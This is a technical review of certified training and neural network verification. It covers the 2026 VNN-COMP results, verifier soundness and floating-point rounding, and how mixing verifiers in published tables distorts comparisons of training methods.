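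The overall ranking says little about certified training, because most of the benchmarks concern other things, such as aircraft collision avoidance and power grids.

### Sixty thousand verification tasks

One new benchmark, "Challenging Certified Training", contains only networks produced by certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, a co-author of the competition report, trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, in its standard configuration with a 1,000-second limit. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%) undecided. The last column of the table adds the undecided share to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

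| Network | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Undecided (%) | Certified plus undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255, CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, wide CNN7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, CNN7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, wide CNN7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255, CNN7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
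| TinyImageNet 1/255, wide CNN7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 2/255, the standard CNN7's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide one's, but the wide network has 1,433 undecided images. If at least 577 of them are robust, its true robust accuracy exceeds the standard network's certified accuracy. The ranges of possible robust accuracy also overlap at the other two settings, so even after 1,000 seconds per image, these results do not show which width is more robust.

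The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours, far too little to run every competitor on 60,000 tasks. Kaulen therefore sorted the tasks into four groups by how long alpha-beta-CROWN had needed: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, or no answer. For each network, he drew two images from each of the first two groups and three from each of the last two. This gave 60 instances, 18 of which alpha-beta-CROWN had failed to settle.

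Six hours for 60 instances averages 360 seconds each. NeuralSAT received credit for a proof that took 531 seconds, so the time limits were not uniform.

### How the tools did on certified networks

The next table lists the results of four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one. The last two columns give the number of proofs on two older benchmarks, each with 200 instances on residual networks and a 100-second limit.

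| Tool | Certified training: proved | Certified training: refuted | Solved of 60 | CIFAR-100: proved | TinyImageNet: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 | 127 | 139 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 | 125 | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 | 104 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 | 88 | 75 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Vibecheck almost matched alpha-beta-CROWN on the residual networks but verified five fewer images on the certified ones. PyRAT fell much further behind. It verified roughly 70% as many images as alpha-beta-CROWN on CIFAR-100, but only 22% as many on the certified networks. A tool's results on one family of networks are therefore a poor guide to the certified accuracy it would give on another.

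SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It refuted as many images as the best tools but proved none robust. These networks could still have a certified accuracy above zero with SuperSimple, because the sample contains few easy images. SuperSimple also ran on the machine without a GPU, so slow hardware may have contributed to the result, along with loose bounds.

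The running times for individual instances show that the tools together settled 39 of the 60 instances, proving 27 and refuting 12. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 27, so a cascade of all the competitors would have certified the same images as it did. It missed only one instance that another tool solved, which Vibecheck refuted in 4.2 seconds.

This result is more informative because undecided images make up 30% of the sample, compared with 5% of the full set. Other verifiers therefore had an unusually good chance to prove something that alpha-beta-CROWN could not.

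The instances also appear to be in order of difficulty within each network, judging by the running times. If so, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 36 of the 42 it had solved before, and failed on six that had originally taken more than 100 seconds. Of the 18 it had left undecided, the tools refuted three, and the other 15 remain undecided. SuperSimple's PGD attack found counterexamples for two of those three, in 31 and 10 seconds. Some of the 18 images are therefore not robust, and a longer search for proofs would not have certified them.

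These results cannot be converted into percentage points of certified accuracy. Each of the three undecided images from the wide CNN7 at 2/255 stands for about 478 others, so one extra proof would raise the estimate by 4.8 points, with a very large margin of error. The sample also covers only one training method, and the tools might hardly differ on IBP networks, where the gap between certified and adversarial accuracy is much smaller.

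A more serious limitation is that the 13 tools did not include MN-BaB or OVAL, the complete verifiers behind many earlier certified-training scores. Mao and colleagues found that these two almost always agree, but they did not include alpha-beta-CROWN in that comparison. The 2026 results therefore cannot be used to adjust an old MN-BaB score for comparison with a new alpha-beta-CROWN score. That would require running both tools on the same certified networks with the same budget.

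### Counting wrong answers

Besides failing to find proofs, a verifier with a bug can "prove" an image robust when it is not, which makes certified accuracy too high. Ladner and colleagues list the following numbers of penalised answers in the main track.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Nearly all benchmarks that it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
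| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The penalty column counts both false proofs and answers of "not robust" that lacked a valid counterexample, which can never raise certified accuracy. ACT's three penalties on collision avoidance, for example, were all for properties that other tools proved. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. On the certified-training benchmark, Agate had three penalties and no other tool had any.

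The counts can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so when tools disagree, they require the tool reporting a violation to supply a counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns 10 points, the same as a correct proof.

On one benchmark of vision transformers, the absence of penalties is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and received full marks with no penalty, while alpha-beta-CROWN, the next best, reported proofs for 123. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose an error because its designers had removed nearly all images on which PGD found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

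Some entrants are not designed to be sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation within the range it has seen. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with proving 204 properties.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

A better test needs instances with counterexamples that attacks do not find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) supplies them by training small networks with planted counterexamples. An attack runs during training, and the network is trained so that the attack misses the planted points. The property is known to be false, so a verifier that reports a proof must be wrong, even if every attack fails.

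The test found bugs in three established verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou 2023. The alpha-beta-CROWN bug matters here because so many certified accuracies come from that verifier. The bug does not necessarily make those scores wrong, since it may affect only certain operations or network structures. Stronger attacks may eventually find the planted counterexamples, in which case the test's designers recommend retraining the networks against those attacks.

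SoundnessBench has since become part of the competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every instance in that year's version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. In 2026, five tools each received credit for 14 proofs, so that version apparently also includes properties that hold. On the remaining 46 instances, alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties.

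### When is a counterexample valid?

Computers round numbers, so two programs can compute slightly different scores for the same image. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount. This enlarged the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove an image robust within a radius of 2/255 while another found a misclassified point slightly outside it.

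The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie inside the permitted region, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on that input in one fixed software environment. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty. If the outputs fall short of a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised for it.

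A submitted image that gives the correct class a margin of −0.00003 over its rival refutes any claim of robustness. If the margin is +0.00003, the network still classifies the image correctly, but the tool earns full points because its arithmetic may have produced a slightly negative number. Two tools can therefore still earn full points for opposite answers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle what the right answer would be in exact arithmetic.

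### A proof in real arithmetic and a network that rounds

The same difficulty affects certified accuracy. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the network actually runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format, for instance, rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216.

A network might compute its margin by adding $x$, 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and −0.5, in that order. In real arithmetic, the margin at $x=1$ is 0.5 and the classification is correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first sum rounds to 16,777,216, the second gives 0 and the result is −0.5, so the deployed network picks the wrong class. If the program adds the two large numbers first, the result is 0.5. These weights are extreme, but the example shows that a network's prediction can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which a proof about real numbers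 does not cover.

The verifier rounds too. Let $\hat b$ be the lower bound on the margin that it computes, and let $\eta$ be the most by which its own rounding could have pushed $\hat b$ above a valid bound. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the exact margin $m$ and the margin $\hat m$ that the deployed program computes, over the whole ball. Then

$$\hat m(x')\ \ge\ m(x')-\delta\ \ge\ \hat b-\eta-\delta$$

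The certificate covers the deployed network if $\hat b>\eta+\delta$. A verifier that ignores rounding checks only whether $\hat b>0$.

Branch and bound often produces small values of $\hat b$, because it stops working on a case as soon as the bound becomes positive. A slightly invalid bound still usually gives a correct verdict. The verdict is false only if the ball contains a misclassified point, and the true minimum often lies well above the bound. The certificates most at risk of being false are for images whose true margin comes very close to zero somewhere in the ball.

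Jia and Rinard (2020) produced such failures deliberately in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. For a pretrained network, they searched efficiently for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also designed a network's architecture and weights to make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations.

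*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a smaller example for a different kind of certificate, one based on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. The example network has one input and two tiny weights of opposite sign, so its answer changes as the input crosses zero. Because of rounding, an existing certifier computed a bound of 0, which would mean that no perturbation could change the answer. The paper's certifier gave a safe bound of about $7.3\times10^{-12}$.

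These deliberate constructions show that a verifier that is sound in theory can still be unsound when implemented, but they do not give a rate of false certificates for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

### What attacks can catch, and what a checkable proof would add

A researcher can look for false certificates by attacking the certified images. If an attack succeeds on one of them, either the verifier has a bug or rounding has invalidated the proof. Comparing certified accuracy with adversarial accuracy is a much weaker test. If certified accuracy is higher, at least enough certificates to account for the difference must be false, but there can also be false certificates when it is lower, as it usually is. For example, a hundred certificates for the *CTBENCH* MTL-IBP network at 2/255 could be false without raising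 certified accuracy above adversarial accuracy, as long as the attack failed on those images.

The test is also weaker because many verifiers attack an image first and try to prove robustness only if the attack fails. Repeating that attack on the certified images will therefore find few or no counterexamples, even if many certificates are false. The second attack has to be stronger or of a different kind, and SoundnessBench shows that counterexamples can be hidden from standard attacks.

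Checking the intermediate bounds is more sensitive because it can reveal a bug without finding a misclassified image. ACT does this by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing the results with the computed bounds. If a neuron's interval is $[0,1]$ and a permitted image gives it the value 1.2, the bounds are wrong, even if the final verdict of robust is correct. The check still depends on sampling a point where the error shows.

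A checkable proof would remove that dependence. A counterexample is already easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. For a proof by branch and bound, the verifier could save the final list of cases and the slopes and multipliers that gave each case a positive bound. A small separate program would then recompute each bound once and confirm that the cases cover the whole ball.

For the three-ReLU network from the section on verifiers, the saved proof would need only the split at $x=0$ and a multiplier of $\beta=1$ for each half. The proof can be checked without knowing how the verifier found the split or the multiplier, since any non-negative $\beta$ gives a valid bound. So a bug in the search could waste time but could not produce a false certificate that passes the check.

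The drawback of these proofs is their size, since an image that takes thousands of cases to prove needs thousands of entries in its proof, and a test set has thousands of images. The 2026 competition did not require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues cite growing research on producing them and name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. The formally verified certifier relies instead on a proof that the certification program itself is correct.

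A checker that uses exact arithmetic, or always rounds its bounds downwards, eliminates the verifier's rounding error $\eta$. The deployed network's error $\delta$ remains. Covering it requires either a bound on $\delta$ or a verifier that models the network's floating-point operations directly, such as the mixed-integer verifier cited in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). That model must match the software and hardware that will run the network, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

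## How published comparisons have mixed verifiers

Papers that introduce a training method usually compare it with earlier methods in a results table, and most readers learn the ranking of methods from these tables. The tables are observational evidence, because the developers of each method chose the verifier for their own networks and later papers copied the resulting scores. The next table lists the certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 that Müller and colleagues and Mao and colleagues quote from the original papers.

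| Training method | Year | Verifier | Published certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2019 | Interval bounds | 53.97 |
| COLT | 2020 | Mixed-integer programming | 60.5 |
| IBP (Shi and colleagues) | 2021 | Interval bounds | 52.85 |
| IBP-R | 2022 | OVAL | 61.97 |
| SABR | 2022 | MN-BaB | 62.84 |
| TAPS | 2023 | Branch and bound | 61.56 |
| STAPS | 2023 | Branch and bound | 62.98 |
| MTL-IBP | 2023 | OVAL | 63.24 |

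Both scores from interval bounds are below 54%, and every score from a complete verifier is above 60%. The comparison between SABR and IBP is confounded because both the training method and the verifier change. We therefore can't tell from these figures alone whether SABR scores higher because it trains better networks or because MN-BaB proves more inputs robust than interval bounds do.

Gowal and colleagues verified their networks with an exact solver when they introduced IBP in 2018. But later papers quote the IBP score from Shi and colleagues, who improved the initialisation and regularisation of IBP training in 2021 and verified their networks with interval bounds, a weaker method.

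### The quoted baseline

Mao and colleagues write in their introduction that papers often quote earlier results because of the heavy computation involved, "although the verifier and certification budget differ". The main results table in the SABR paper is an example. According to its caption, the SABR scores come from MN-BaB and the others from the literature. A reader can learn from this that the verifiers differ, but not how much the difference affects the scores.

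The results that Müller and colleagues compared differed in more than the verifier. They quoted each method's best result on any architecture. On TinyImageNet, they trained and tested on images cropped to 56 by 56 pixels, but their table lists SABR's 20.46% beside the 17.87% that Shi and colleagues reported for IBP without this cropping. They partly corrected for the verifier by re-verifying older CIFAR-10 networks, as described earlier.

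Three later studies trained their own baselines and checked them with the same verifier as the networks of interest.

| Study | Verifier | Limit per image | Test images | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB | 1,000 s | Full sets | Retrained, with published scores alongside |
| Kaulen and colleagues | Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,000 s (300 s on MNIST) | Full sets | Retrained, with published scores alongside |
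| De Palma | OVAL | 600 s | Full sets; 500 images for teachers | Retrained four to six times, with published scores in an appendix |

These three studies do not mix verifiers when comparing their own results, but they also compare those results with published scores, some of which came from different verifiers. Mao and colleagues mark the scores that exceed the published ones and conclude that the improvements prove their implementation is effective. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, however, the published scores came from interval bounds and the new ones from MN-BaB. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the stronger results of older methods to better tuning, although some of the published scores came from a weaker verifier.

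Clean accuracy offers a partial check, because changing the verifier does not affect it for a fixed network. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues found a network with nearly six points more clean accuracy than the best earlier result. A stronger verifier can still contribute indirectly to such a gain by letting researchers choose a network with higher clean accuracy without losing certified accuracy.

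### Where IBP's extra 3.14 points came from

*CTBENCH* reports a certified accuracy of 55.99% for IBP at 2/255, up from the 52.85% published earlier. Both the weights and the verifier changed. Separating their effects completely would take four scores, one for each network under each verifier. The table lists the available scores for this case and two similar ones.

| Case | Verifier | Published network (%) | *CTBENCH* network (%) |
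|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 52.85 | 54.22 |
| IBP, 2/255 | MN-BaB | Weights not published | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 53.97 | 49.92 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | MN-BaB | 58.19 | 57.11 |
| IBP, 8/255 | Interval bounds | 34.97 | Unknown |
| IBP, 8/255 | MN-BaB | 35.30 | 35.28 |

For IBP at 2/255, three of the four scores are known. Replacing the published network with the new one, while keeping interval bounds, adds 1.37 points. Replacing interval bounds with MN-BaB on the new network adds another 1.77:

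$$55.99-52.85=\underbrace{(54.22-52.85)}_{\text{network: }1.37}+\underbrace{(55.99-54.22)}_{\text{verifier: }1.77}$$

By this calculation, the verifier accounts for 56% of the rise. Changing the verifier first might give a different split, because MN-BaB might add more or less than 1.77 points to the older network. Calculating that split requires the older network's score with MN-BaB, which nobody can measure without the original weights.

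The order in which the network and verifier are changed can greatly alter the effect attributed to each. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 also rose by exactly 3.14 points, from 53.97% to 57.11%, and scores are available for all four combinations of network and verifier. The verifier accounts for more than the whole rise in either order. If the network is changed first, the new network lowers the score by 4.05 points and the new verifier then raises it by 7.19. If the verifier is changed first, it raises the score by 4.22 points and the new network then lowers it by 1.08.

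When MN-BaB verifies both networks, the older CROWN-IBP network has higher certified accuracy than the retrained one, and its clean accuracy is 3.67 points higher. *CTBENCH* nevertheless marks 57.11% as an improvement on the literature. The comparison is imperfect because the architectures differ and the older weights are probably not exactly the ones that produced the published score.

For IBP at 8/255, the published weights do match the reported clean accuracy. Certified accuracy rises by 0.31 points, from 34.97% to 35.28%. Verifying the published network with MN-BaB adds 0.33 points and retraining subtracts 0.02, so the verifier explains the whole rise here too.

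### What the training changes contributed

The 1.37 points credited to the new IBP network at 2/255 reflect several changes and some luck. Mao and colleagues trained with three random seeds and got an average of 55.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, so the network that scored 55.99% is about one standard deviation above average. If MN-BaB also adds 1.77 points to the average network, that network would score about 53.55% with interval bounds, only 0.70 points above the published 52.85%.

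This adjustment understates the benefit of the new training, because published scores are often lucky too. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. The best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the older training varied as much as the new, its average score would have been about 52.3%, and the new training would have contributed about 1.3 points. This estimate is rough because its standard deviation comes from only three runs.

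One of the training changes was L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that reduces overfitting. An ablation in *CTBENCH* varied the weight of this penalty for IBP at 2/255:

| L1 weight | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.81 | 55.45 |
| 0.000001 | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| 0.000002 | 66.15 | 55.01 |
| 0.000005 | 65.41 | 54.11 |

Without the L1 penalty, certified accuracy is still 2.60 points above the published score. The best setting adds 0.54 points, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds. Mao and colleagues also chose this setting by its score on the final evaluation images, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the gain. L1 regularisation may have helped, but this experiment is weak evidence that it did.

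The other tuned settings for this network kept their usual values, so it was trained at the test radius of 2/255 with only the robust loss. Apart from L1 regularisation and chance, any gain from training must therefore come from other parts of the procedure, such as the training schedule or the handling of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Mao and colleagues found that some earlier programs changed these statistics several times within one training step, so the clean loss and the robust loss applied to slightly different networks. They set the statistics once per step.

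They explain in an appendix why they cannot fully separate the effects of their changes. Correcting batch normalisation let them train on a mixture of clean and robust loss, whereas the earlier programs had to use the robust loss alone. The old programs have no equivalent setting, so they cannot test the tuning without the correction. They also note that running the original programs with the same hyperparameters rarely reproduces the published scores, because those were the best of three runs.

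Anyone with the weights can change the verifier without changing anything else, so neither obstacle applies to it. The appendix discusses batch normalisation and hyperparameters but does not list the verifier among the factors to separate, even though the verifier's effect is the easiest to measure.

They partly separate the sources of improvement in only one case, IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3. The published score was 93.10%. The same hyperparameters gave 93.18% in their program, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%. The new program and new verifier together therefore added only 0.08 points, while tuning added 0.62. The verifier probably accounts for little of the rise on MNIST, whereas it accounts for all of the rise for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and roughly half at 2/255.

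A test on a smaller network, CNN5, suggests that the training program can matter much more than this. With the same hyperparameters, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% in *CTBENCH* and 81.81% in the program that De Palma and colleagues had released with MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP reached 92.49% and 91.45%, respectively. The hyperparameters were tuned on CNN7 and may have suited one program better than the other. Still, the 11-point gap for IBP shows that verifying every network in the same way does not make a comparison fair if the baseline was trained badly.

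### The size of the newer methods' lead

Whether the quoted baselines changed the conclusions depends on the size of the claimed advance. The next table gives each newer method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy, first from the published scores and then from *CTBENCH*, which checked every network with MN-BaB.

| Method | 2/255, published (points) | 2/255, same verifier (points) | 8/255, published (points) | 8/255, same verifier (points) |
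|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPS | 8.71 | 5.28 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| SABR | 9.99 | 7.62 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| STAPS | 10.13 | 8.22 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| MTL-IBP | 10.39 | 8.42 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

Quoting an interval-bound score exaggerated the advance at 2/255, but most of it remains. The leads shrink by about two to three and a half points, partly because of retraining, but all remain above five. The verifier accounts for 1.77 points, about a sixth of MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP.

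The exaggeration was larger for CROWN-IBP. MTL-IBP's published certified accuracy is 9.27 points higher than CROWN-IBP's. MN-BaB certified 58.19% for the same CROWN-IBP network, which cuts the lead by nearly half, to 5.05 points.

At 8/255, the verifier's effect is similar in size to the differences that papers reported. Changing the verifier added 0.33 points to the published IBP network's certified accuracy, which is twice SABR's published lead and 70% of MTL-IBP's. The remaining leads are also smaller than the random variation in training. Over three seeds, the standard deviations of the five methods ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 points. On this evidence, none of the newer methods is clearly better than IBP in certified accuracy at this radius.

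Methods such as MTL-IBP seemed to have an advantage in clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP reached 54.28% and IBP reached 48.51%. A different verifier cannot explain that gap, but tuning can explain part of it. Kaulen and colleagues searched over many more training settings and found much smaller differences in clean accuracy at 8/255. Among their networks with high clean accuracy, IBP and CROWN-IBP even gave the best certified accuracy.

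The clearest reversal of a published lead is on TinyImageNet at 1/255. SABR's published certified accuracy was 20.46%, against 17.93% for CROWN-IBP, but in *CTBENCH* CROWN-IBP reached 22.14% and SABR 20.96%. No verifier could have raised SABR's score to 22.14%, because the network's accuracy under attack was only 21.16%. The two comparisons differed in verifier, image size and training, and which of these caused the reversal cannot be determined from the available scores.

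The reversal also disappeared when Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods over a wider range of settings. The best combinations of clean and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet then all came from SABR and MTL-IBP. Using a common verifier had removed one source of error from the *CTBENCH* comparison, but the SABR network in that comparison was probably far from the best SABR could produce.

Differences between verifiers matter less among the newer methods, because all of the published scores came from branch and bound, and MN-BaB and OVAL almost always agree. The published leads are still unreliable. SABR leads IBP-R by 0.87 points in the published scores, but by an average of 2.70 points when De Palma retrained both and checked them with OVAL, so the quoted baseline had made the newer method look worse. MTL-IBP leads SABR by 0.40 points in the published scores but trails it by 0.33 points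 in De Palma's averages. Training and chance are more likely explanations for these changes than the verifier.

### Reasons for quoting

Researchers have practical reasons to quote old scores, since running branch and bound on every baseline can take days of GPU time per network, and more for several seeds. Müller and colleagues needed about 28 hours to verify their own SABR networks on CIFAR-10 and 34 hours on MNIST. A group with few GPUs might have to choose between re-verifying old networks and testing its own method properly.

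Müller and colleagues could not re-verify IBP at 2/255 because nobody had published the network, and they left out IBP-R because neither its code nor its networks were public.

Retraining a baseline solves the problem of missing weights, but the new network may be worse than the original because the group retraining it has less incentive to tune it well than its developers had. Quoting the published score avoids this risk. The CROWN-IBP network in *CTBENCH* reached 32.59% at 8/255, below the published 33.38%, which widened MTL-IBP's lead from 2.06 points to 2.82. Loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the training loss directly instead of bounding the margin for each class, may have contributed to the lower score. *CTBENCH* used it, but Kaulen and colleagues generally got better results on CIFAR-10 without it.

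A defender of quoted scores could also argue that a training method and its verifier belong together. IBP networks are useful partly because interval bounds can certify them in milliseconds. Running interval bounds on every network would be consistent, but it would put SABR and MTL-IBP far behind IBP at 2/255. Other networks, such as SortNet, get their guarantees from an architecture that limits how fast their outputs can change, so they need no branch and bound. Müller and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 35.13% for SABR. That comparison mixes certification methods, but SortNet would still rank above the SABR and MTL-IBP networks in *CTBENCH*, because their accuracy under attack is about 36% and no sound verifier could certify more than that.

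The argument justifies comparing complete packages of training and verification, but not crediting the whole difference in certified accuracy to the training method. A paper that compares packages would also need to report how much compute each verifier uses, since a score that takes seconds for the whole test set and one that takes days of GPU time are different achievements.

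## Proposals for fixing the verifier and the budget

Researchers who agree that every comparison needs a stated verifier and budget may still disagree about which ones to use, often because they are asking different questions. Some want to know how robust a network is, others what a verifier can prove about it within a given budget, and others how good the training method is. A policy that suits one of these questions can give misleading answers to another.

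### One strong verifier and one long limit

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues put every certifiably trained network through the same cascade with the same 1,000-second limit. They also used one GPU model within each test setting, using an RTX 2080 Ti for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and an L4 for TinyImageNet and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

This policy is best for measuring how robust a network is. A stronger verifier with more time brings certified accuracy closer to true robust accuracy, and no network gets a lower score because its developers used a weaker verifier.

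But the same limit can leave far more images undecided for an MTL-IBP network than for an IBP network. The policy also takes a lot of computation. The certification times that Mao and colleagues list for their six networks at 2/255 add up to about 322 GPU-hours, compared with about 71 for training. With three seeds per method, certification would take about 970 GPU-hours.

A defender can reply that the first problem is at least measurable, because the undecided share shows how far each score could still rise. The computing time also has a natural limit. Mao and colleagues found that pooling the proofs of MN-BaB and OVAL improved certified accuracy only marginally and took far longer, so they used MN-BaB alone. This supports using a single strong verifier, but it does not show that strong verifiers are interchangeable. NeuralSAT, for example, fell well behind alpha-beta-CROWN on certifiably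 trained networks in the 2026 competition.

### Cheap verification as the goal

Kaulen and colleagues urge researchers to develop training methods whose networks need little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. Their main reason is that fair evaluation already needs so much computation that it may exclude groups without large clusters.

There is also a practical argument, which the proposals do not make. A user who needs a certificate for each new image cannot wait 17 minutes for it. Such a user needs to know what a verifier can prove within a given time, and proofs that arrive after 900 seconds have little value to them.

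At 2/255, their best MTL-IBP network has 862 more certified images than their best IBP network, and verifying an MTL-IBP network takes on average 111 more GPU-hours than verifying an IBP network. If that average difference holds for the two best networks, each additional certified image takes roughly eight minutes of GPU time.

An objection comes from an appendix to the same paper, where Kaulen and colleagues write that final results in academic papers need long time limits to reach the strongest certified accuracies.

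The two statements are compatible because the appendix is about measuring existing networks, while the call for verification that needs little computation is about which networks to build next. For current SABR and MTL-IBP networks, a short time limit misses images that a longer search can certify. If a future method produced networks whose robust images all had quick proofs, extending the limit beyond a few seconds would barely raise certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for finding good training configurations, not for measuring the robustness of current networks. They think a group that has to save computation should shorten the time limit before it reduces the number of configurations it tries.

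Another objection is that a verifier that uses little compute favors networks trained to suit it, as the reversed rankings under interval bounds showed. But such a verifier could use branch and bound with a ten-second limit instead of interval bounds. Kaulen and colleagues do not say how much compute would be acceptable, so anyone adopting the goal would have to choose a limit and justify it by the intended use.

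### The verifier a method was built for

A training method makes some kinds of proof easier than others, so one option is to judge each method with the verifier its developers had in mind. De Palma and colleagues reasoned similarly when they introduced IBP-R in 2022, although they did not propose a general rule for comparisons. They observed that methods that train on upper bounds of the worst-case loss, such as IBP, typically gain little from a verifier tighter than the one used in training. Hybrid methods such as COLT and IBP-R instead rely on a tight verifier after training. IBP-R shrinks the triangles that enclose unstable ReLUs, so De Palma and colleagues verified its networks with beta-CROWN, which works with those triangles.

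This policy measures how good a training method is when people use it as intended. Verifying an IBP-R network with interval bounds alone would make the method look useless, and running branch and bound for days on an IBP network would mostly waste computation.

Later measurements only partly support this observation. In *CTBENCH* at 2/255, MN-BaB gave certified accuracy about two points higher than the matching training bounds did, for both the IBP and the CROWN-IBP network. This gain is much smaller than the one on the MTL-IBP network, but it is larger than many of the leads that papers report, so verifying each network with its own training bounds can still change which method ranks higher in a close comparison.

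De Palma and colleagues' results show how much the choice of verifier can matter. The average certified accuracy of IBP-R at 2/255 was 61.97%, which is 1.47 points above the published 60.5% for COLT. When they retrained COLT and checked it with their own verifier, its average rose to 61.88%, reducing the lead to 0.09 points. Retraining may account for some of the change.

As a compromise, supporters of matched verifiers could accept running every network through one cascade that includes each method's intended verifier. This keeps the fairness of matching while evaluating all networks with the same set of verifiers.

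### A ladder of scores

The remaining policy is to report each network's certified accuracy under IBP, CROWN, and branch and bound, along with the share of images left undecided. None of these papers proposes this as a standard, but Mao and colleagues report most of these figures in the appendix that compares IBP, CROWN-IBP and MN-BaB on the same networks.

The top score and the undecided share together give a range for the network's robustness, while the lower scores show how much a user can prove with little compute. Readers can see from these scores that the MTL-IBP network is more robust than the IBP network but takes far more compute to certify.

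A cascade already records which verifier certified each image, so it produces a version of the ladder without extra computation. The middle score counts the images certified by either IBP or CROWN and can be higher than the score of CROWN alone, so a paper should state whether its scores are cumulative.

Reporting several scores does make selective reporting easier. A group with an IBP variant could emphasize the IBP score, a group with an MTL-IBP variant could emphasize the branch-and-bound score, and both could claim first place. Choosing the main score before running the verifiers removes most of this freedom. A group that claims greater robustness would commit to the branch-and-bound score and the undecided share, and a group that claims certification with less compute would commit to a score at a stated compute budget.

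### Default or tuned settings

Any of these policies also needs a rule for the verifier's settings. Kaulen and colleagues used the default settings, except for batch size, to avoid favouring any training method.

De Palma and colleagues measured how much the rule for choosing which ReLU to split can matter. They changed only this setting when verifying an IBP-R network for 2/255 on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, excluding the misclassified ones.

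| Branching rule | Average time (s) | Timed out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UPB, their new rule | 113 | 5.70 |
| FSB | 128 | 6.22 |
| SR, an older rule | 216 | 11.66 |

The percentages correspond to 22, 24 and 45 of 386 images. Replacing SR with UPB therefore settled 23 more images. If all 23 were robust, certified accuracy on the 500 images would rise by 4.6 percentage points.

Verifier settings, unlike training settings, can be tuned on the test set without inflating certified accuracy. A sound verifier's proofs are valid whichever settings found them, so even counting every image that any of ten configurations proves robust cannot push certified accuracy above the true robust accuracy on the test set. For training, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their searches on CIFAR-10 with a validation set of 20% of the training images in place of the test set. At 2/255, every resulting front of clean and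 certified accuracy was worse than the one tuned on test images, which they take as evidence that earlier papers had overstated performance on new data.

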